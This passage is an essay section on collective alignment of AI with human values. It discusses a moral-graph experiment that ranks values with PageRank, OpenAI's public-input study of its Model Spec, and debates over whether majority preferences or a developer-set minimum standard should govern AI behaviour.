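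If most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given situation, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. They call the resulting network of values and arrows a moral graph. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that ranks highly. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. B and C have each won one comparison, but C ranks higher because it beat a value that had itself beaten another. With the usual settings, C gets about 47 per cent of the total score, B gets 34 per cent and A gets 18 per cent.

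The 500 participants, who were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89 per cent said they felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also tried the voting method from Collective Constitutional AI, and their own scored higher on every question they compared. These results show that people liked the process, which is good for a process about abortion, but they don't show that the values it ranked highest were the best ones.

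The researchers also tested whether the graph would favour people with relevant experience. They found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "informed autonomy", which came up in 22 per cent of them. As the researchers included more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they simply counted votes.

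This suggests a way to avoid defining a competent judge in advance, as Hume and Mill had to. Here everyone takes part, and experienced people's values may still rank highest. But the evidence comes from one value on one topic, and most of the 60 interviews produced other values. Someone who has considered an abortion knows better than most people what the decision is like, just as a former slave knows what slavery is like. But opponents of abortion would say that the answer also depends on the moral status of the foetus, and that she knows no more about that than they do.

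Mill also wanted his judges to have experienced both pleasures they compared. The participants here only had to read a story about someone else, which the language model had written to make the change look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. One could test this by giving other participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If they thought this person had become wiser too, the arrows would reflect the quality of the stories.

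### Public input into a company's principles

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said that the company wanted to consider much broader public input in future. *Collective alignment* (2025) then described how the company had used the public's judgements to propose changes to the Spec.

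About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

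The 80 per cent is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI points out that the AI model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. The model may sometimes have agreed with the participants because of what it had learned from people like them, regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The more authority a rule had in the Model Spec, the less likely the company was to change it. The company didn't ask the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

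The participants therefore had a voice only in the sense that they were heard before someone else decided. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but the company can decline that feedback, so "control" is too strong a word.

OpenAI had a good reason to consider more than the proposals' popularity. The participants judged individual answers, so someone could reasonably approve of one persuasive political message without thinking about what would happen if a model wrote millions of them for different voters. The company took such risks into account, as a responsible developer should, but it alone decided whether they were serious enough to justify overriding what the public wanted.

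### When people agree on bad values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to any attempt to make AI follow people's combined preferences. They argue that democratic agreement doesn't guarantee correct values, since majorities have often supported discrimination. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Consensual same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries. An AI that represented local opinion would have to side with the majority in such places.

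Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that if developers train a model to win raters' approval, it is aligned with the rating procedure and not necessarily with justice. He treats preferences as evidence about the right values but not as the final standard.

Neuman asks whether language models could help. They have learned from the writing of rich and poor people in many cultures, but have no class or nationality of their own. They might come close to the impartiality of Rawls's original position by combining many points of view instead of hiding them. He is cautious, because models also reflect what their texts leave out and how companies have trained them, and a calm compromise can conceal disagreement. The idea also gives people a voice in proportion to how much they and others have written about their views, so the ancient city's slaves would have had very little say.

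Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no preference may override. An AI must solve people's problems competently, accurately, honestly and lawfully. Beyond that, it can adapt to different cultures, for example in how much its career advice assumes that people put their own ambitions before their families. They argue that none of these four requirements depends on popular opinion. We can check accuracy against the facts and competence against results. An honest AI doesn't assert what it represents as false, and the rule of law depends on whether officials apply the rules predictably.

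This floor would stop an AI from flattering its users or helping them bribe officials. It is much less clear that it would stop an AI from helping a creditor enslave a debtor in the ancient city. The AI could trace the debtor competently, state the debt accurately and honestly, and follow a law that the courts apply to every citizen in the same way. Kazeev and Phan allow an AI to refuse requests that are lawful but harmful, but to decide that the creditor's request is too harmful, the AI needs a view about how much the debtor's freedom matters. Similarly, accuracy requires an AI to tell parents that hitting children harms them, but concluding that parents shouldn't hit their children takes a moral judgement.

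Someone also has to set the floor and enforce it. The strongest reply to Kazeev and Phan is that developers who set values without public agreement exercise power over people who can't hold them to account. This is what Gabriel means when he warns of domination. Tan and colleagues likewise argue that a single AI built to serve all of humanity would probably lead to "a tyranny of creator values". Even a developer with good intentions and correct values would still have to explain what gives it the authority to decide for everyone else.

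Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor with the reasons for it, so that regulators, researchers and the communities it affects could challenge it, though that is much less power than being able to change it. They add that systems said to follow human preferences actually follow the preferences of the raters the developer paid. They are right, but this supports asking more people at least as much as it supports relying less on what people say.

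Asking more people wouldn't remove the developers' power either. In the moral graph trial, 500 people judged which values were wiser, but Klingefjord and colleagues chose the three questions, defined "wiser" and picked the language model that wrote the stories. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants saw, and says this shaped their feedback.

The objection about bad values and the reply about power are compatible because they concern different questions. Tugendhat's mother probably found a better solution than her children would have, but she still wronged them by deciding for them. Similarly, a company could choose better values than the public would and still have no right to impose them. The public could also authorize a company to use certain values without making those values correct. A debtor who loses his freedom because of an AI's rules can complain both that he had no say in them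 and that they are wrong. Giving him one vote among millions would answer only the first complaint.
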